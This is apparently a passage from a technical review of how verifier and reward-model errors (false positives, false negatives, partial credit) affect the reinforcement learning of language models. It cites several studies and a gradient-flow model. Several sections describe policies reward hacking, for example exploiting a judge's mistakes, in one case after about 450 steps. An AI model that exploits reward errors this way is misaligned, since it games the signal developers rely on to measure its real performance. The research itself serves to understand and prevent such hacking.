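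A percentage sets the level of both interventions, but it measures different things. For false negatives, it is the rate at which genuine rewards are removed, and for false positives, it is the share of the map given an undeserved reward. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 10 of them carry a genuine reward of 1. At 10%, the false-negative version removes about one reward, while the false-positive version adds about 100 small ones, which together are worth as much as all the genuine rewards. The experiment therefore supports the claim that false positives do more harm when the two rates are roughly equal and wrong states greatly outnumber right ones. It doesn't show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

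The simulations in which agents could collect rewards for instructions in any order show how much harm false positives can do, but judging whether they do more harm than false negatives also requires a comparable figure for false negatives.

A less controlled comparison combines the learned rewards with DEIR, the exploration method. Adding the original Pixl2R reward to DEIR lowered the Minigrid score from 55.5 to 17.3, and adding ELLM- lowered it to 30.9. With BiMI, the stricter version of the reward, the scores were 57.7 and 56.2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that BiMI may reject more correct behaviour, but they consider the trade worthwhile.

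Swapping one kind of error for the other did not help in Crafter, where BiMI without DEIR lowered both scores. BiMI also changes how often the agent is rewarded and by how much, so even the Minigrid gains don't isolate the effect of the swap.

Huang and colleagues caution that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, so their results may overstate the harm from false positives. They also accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help an agent explore, provided the reward doesn't overestimate the behaviour's value.

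### A claim about precision, later withdrawn

Plesner and colleagues originally advised developers to increase a verifier's precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct) even if its recall (the share of correct outputs that it accepts) fell. They based this advice on a comparison of two judging models on short Python exercises. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the 4-billion-parameter judge had lower precision than the 30-billion-parameter one, and training with the smaller judge produced a much worse policy.

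The latest revision says that this comparison cannot show that false positives are worse. Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it had trained, and precision depends on how often that policy is right. Low precision can therefore result from bad training as well as cause it. The two judges may also have made different kinds of mistakes, and each trained only one policy.

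The revision also includes a test with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, from 5% to 50% each. It looks like the experiment that the question needs, but its design makes the two errors interchangeable. For each group of rollouts, one random draw decided whether to turn every failed test into a pass, and another decided whether to turn every pass into a fail. If only the first happens, every rollout gets the full reward. If only the second happens, no rollout gets any. All the rewards are equal in both cases, so all the advantages are zero. If both happen, the rewards are reversed. Exchanging the two rates leaves the probabilities of learning, learning nothing and learning backwards unchanged. (The separate penalty for badly formatted answers doesn't solve this problem.)

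The ten settings with more false positives than false negatives had an average best score of 0.881, compared with 0.887 when the two rates were exchanged. Each setting had only one random seed, so a difference that small is consistent with the predicted tie. A single pair of results could mislead, because the pairs differ in which setting scored higher. With 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, the best score was 0.878, compared with 0.896 when the rates were exchanged. With 50% false positives and 15% false negatives, it was 0.886, compared with 0.860.

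A better test would introduce errors into the judgments of individual rollouts, with only false positives in some runs and only false negatives in others. It would match the two kinds of error by rate in one version and by count in another, and include models that start at different accuracies. On these Python exercises, the untrained Qwen model scored 0.487 and the trained one about 0.9. If those scores roughly represent the chance of a correct program, the equation predicts that false negatives would do more harm at equal rates, which is the opposite of the original advice.

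### When false negatives are the main problem

In mathematics, false negatives can matter more than false positives simply because rule-based checkers make many false negatives and few false positives. *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025) reported that false negatives affected more than 38% of model responses in one mathematics dataset and harmed training. That figure is a share of all responses, not just correct ones, so it isn't a false-negative rate. Training improved when a small language model, also called TinyV, rechecked the answers that the rules rejected.

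These results don't show that false negatives are worse in general. Plesner and colleagues noted in their early version that Xu and colleagues did not examine false-positive rates. In the revision, they add that the two studies made different comparisons. TinyV supplements a verifier that already accepts few wrong answers, whereas the Python experiment replaced the verifier with a judge. It can be true both that recovering rejected answers helps and that a judge with high recall can train a policy badly.

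Other experiments with rechecking had mixed results. Adding general-verifier to a rule-based checker improved the trained policies, but a fine-tuned judge made new mistakes that the policies could exploit. TinyV without a correction helped only one of the four models that Cai and colleagues trained. Whether rechecking helps seems to depend on whether the policy can exploit the new false positives, as well as on how many false negatives the judge removes.

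### Errors that harm, errors that don't and errors that help

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on training instead of by whether they make the reward too high or too low. They study policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, and compare the reward used in training with the true reward. An error is harmful if it causes reward hacking or slows the rise in true reward, benign if it makes almost no difference, and beneficial if it makes the true reward rise faster than training on the true reward itself would.

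Their mathematical model has one prompt, a fixed set of possible outputs and exact updates instead of sampled ones. In its simplest version, each output $y$ has a score $z_y$, and a higher score makes the output more probable. During training, the score changes at the rate

$$\dot z_y = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An output therefore gains most if it is both well rewarded and already common.

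| Error in the reward | When it applies | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets more than the best output | no further condition | harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A bad output gets more than the starting average but less than the best output | the bad output is more common than the best one at the start | harmful: can stall training |
| An output gets a wrong reward that is below the starting average | the output is not one of the best | benign |
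| A rare output gets any wrong reward | the output is very improbable at the start | benign |
| A mediocre output gets too little | it is more common than the best output at the start | can be beneficial |

A strict false positive with a reward of 1 lies between the top two rows because the wrong output gets the same reward as a correct one. Its reward can't be below the average, so in this scheme it is benign only if the policy rarely produces it. Undeserved partial credit can also be benign if it is below the average.

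The beneficial error withholds a reward that an output partly deserves, which makes it closer to a false negative than a false positive. But the scheme does not imply that rejecting correct answers is harmless, since the third row excludes the best outputs.

One of the paper's examples shows how withholding a reward can help. The best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is then −0.62. The best output's score grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the mediocre output's at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, which is more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre output almost every time. Training then stalls because the best output has become very rare and its reward is only 0.2 above the average.

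If the training reward for the mediocre output is −1 instead, its score falls slightly and the best output's score starts to rise at once. In simulations, Shang and colleagues found that this error saved more time when the best output was rarer at the start. They also prove that the saving can be arbitrarily long, but the guaranteed ratio between the training times with the true and altered rewards grows slowly. The bounds on those times grow as $1/\pi^{14/13}$ and $1/\pi$ respectively, where $\pi$ is the best output's starting probability, so making that output a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio by a factor of only about 3.

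Shang and colleagues can guarantee that errors on rare outputs stay harmless only if the outputs' starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with the length of training. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore matter in a long one. In one case, a policy began to exploit its judge only after about 450 steps.

Shang and colleagues tested these ideas by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The standard measure of a reward model is the share of examples in which it scores the better response above the worse ones. They changed this measure so that it no longer penalises wrong rankings in which the worse responses still scored below the policy's average, since such responses should not become more common. The new measure was usually better at predicting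 which reward model would train the best policy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help.

The other experiment tested partial credit. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to write responses that met two requirements, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When the untrained model met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it learned both with the stricter reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

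The starting probabilities did not explain every result. For some pairs of requirements with very different starting rates, the model quickly learned both requirements with partial credit but failed with the stricter reward. One likely reason is that it met both requirements too rarely to earn the stricter reward, leaving partial credit as the only learning signal.
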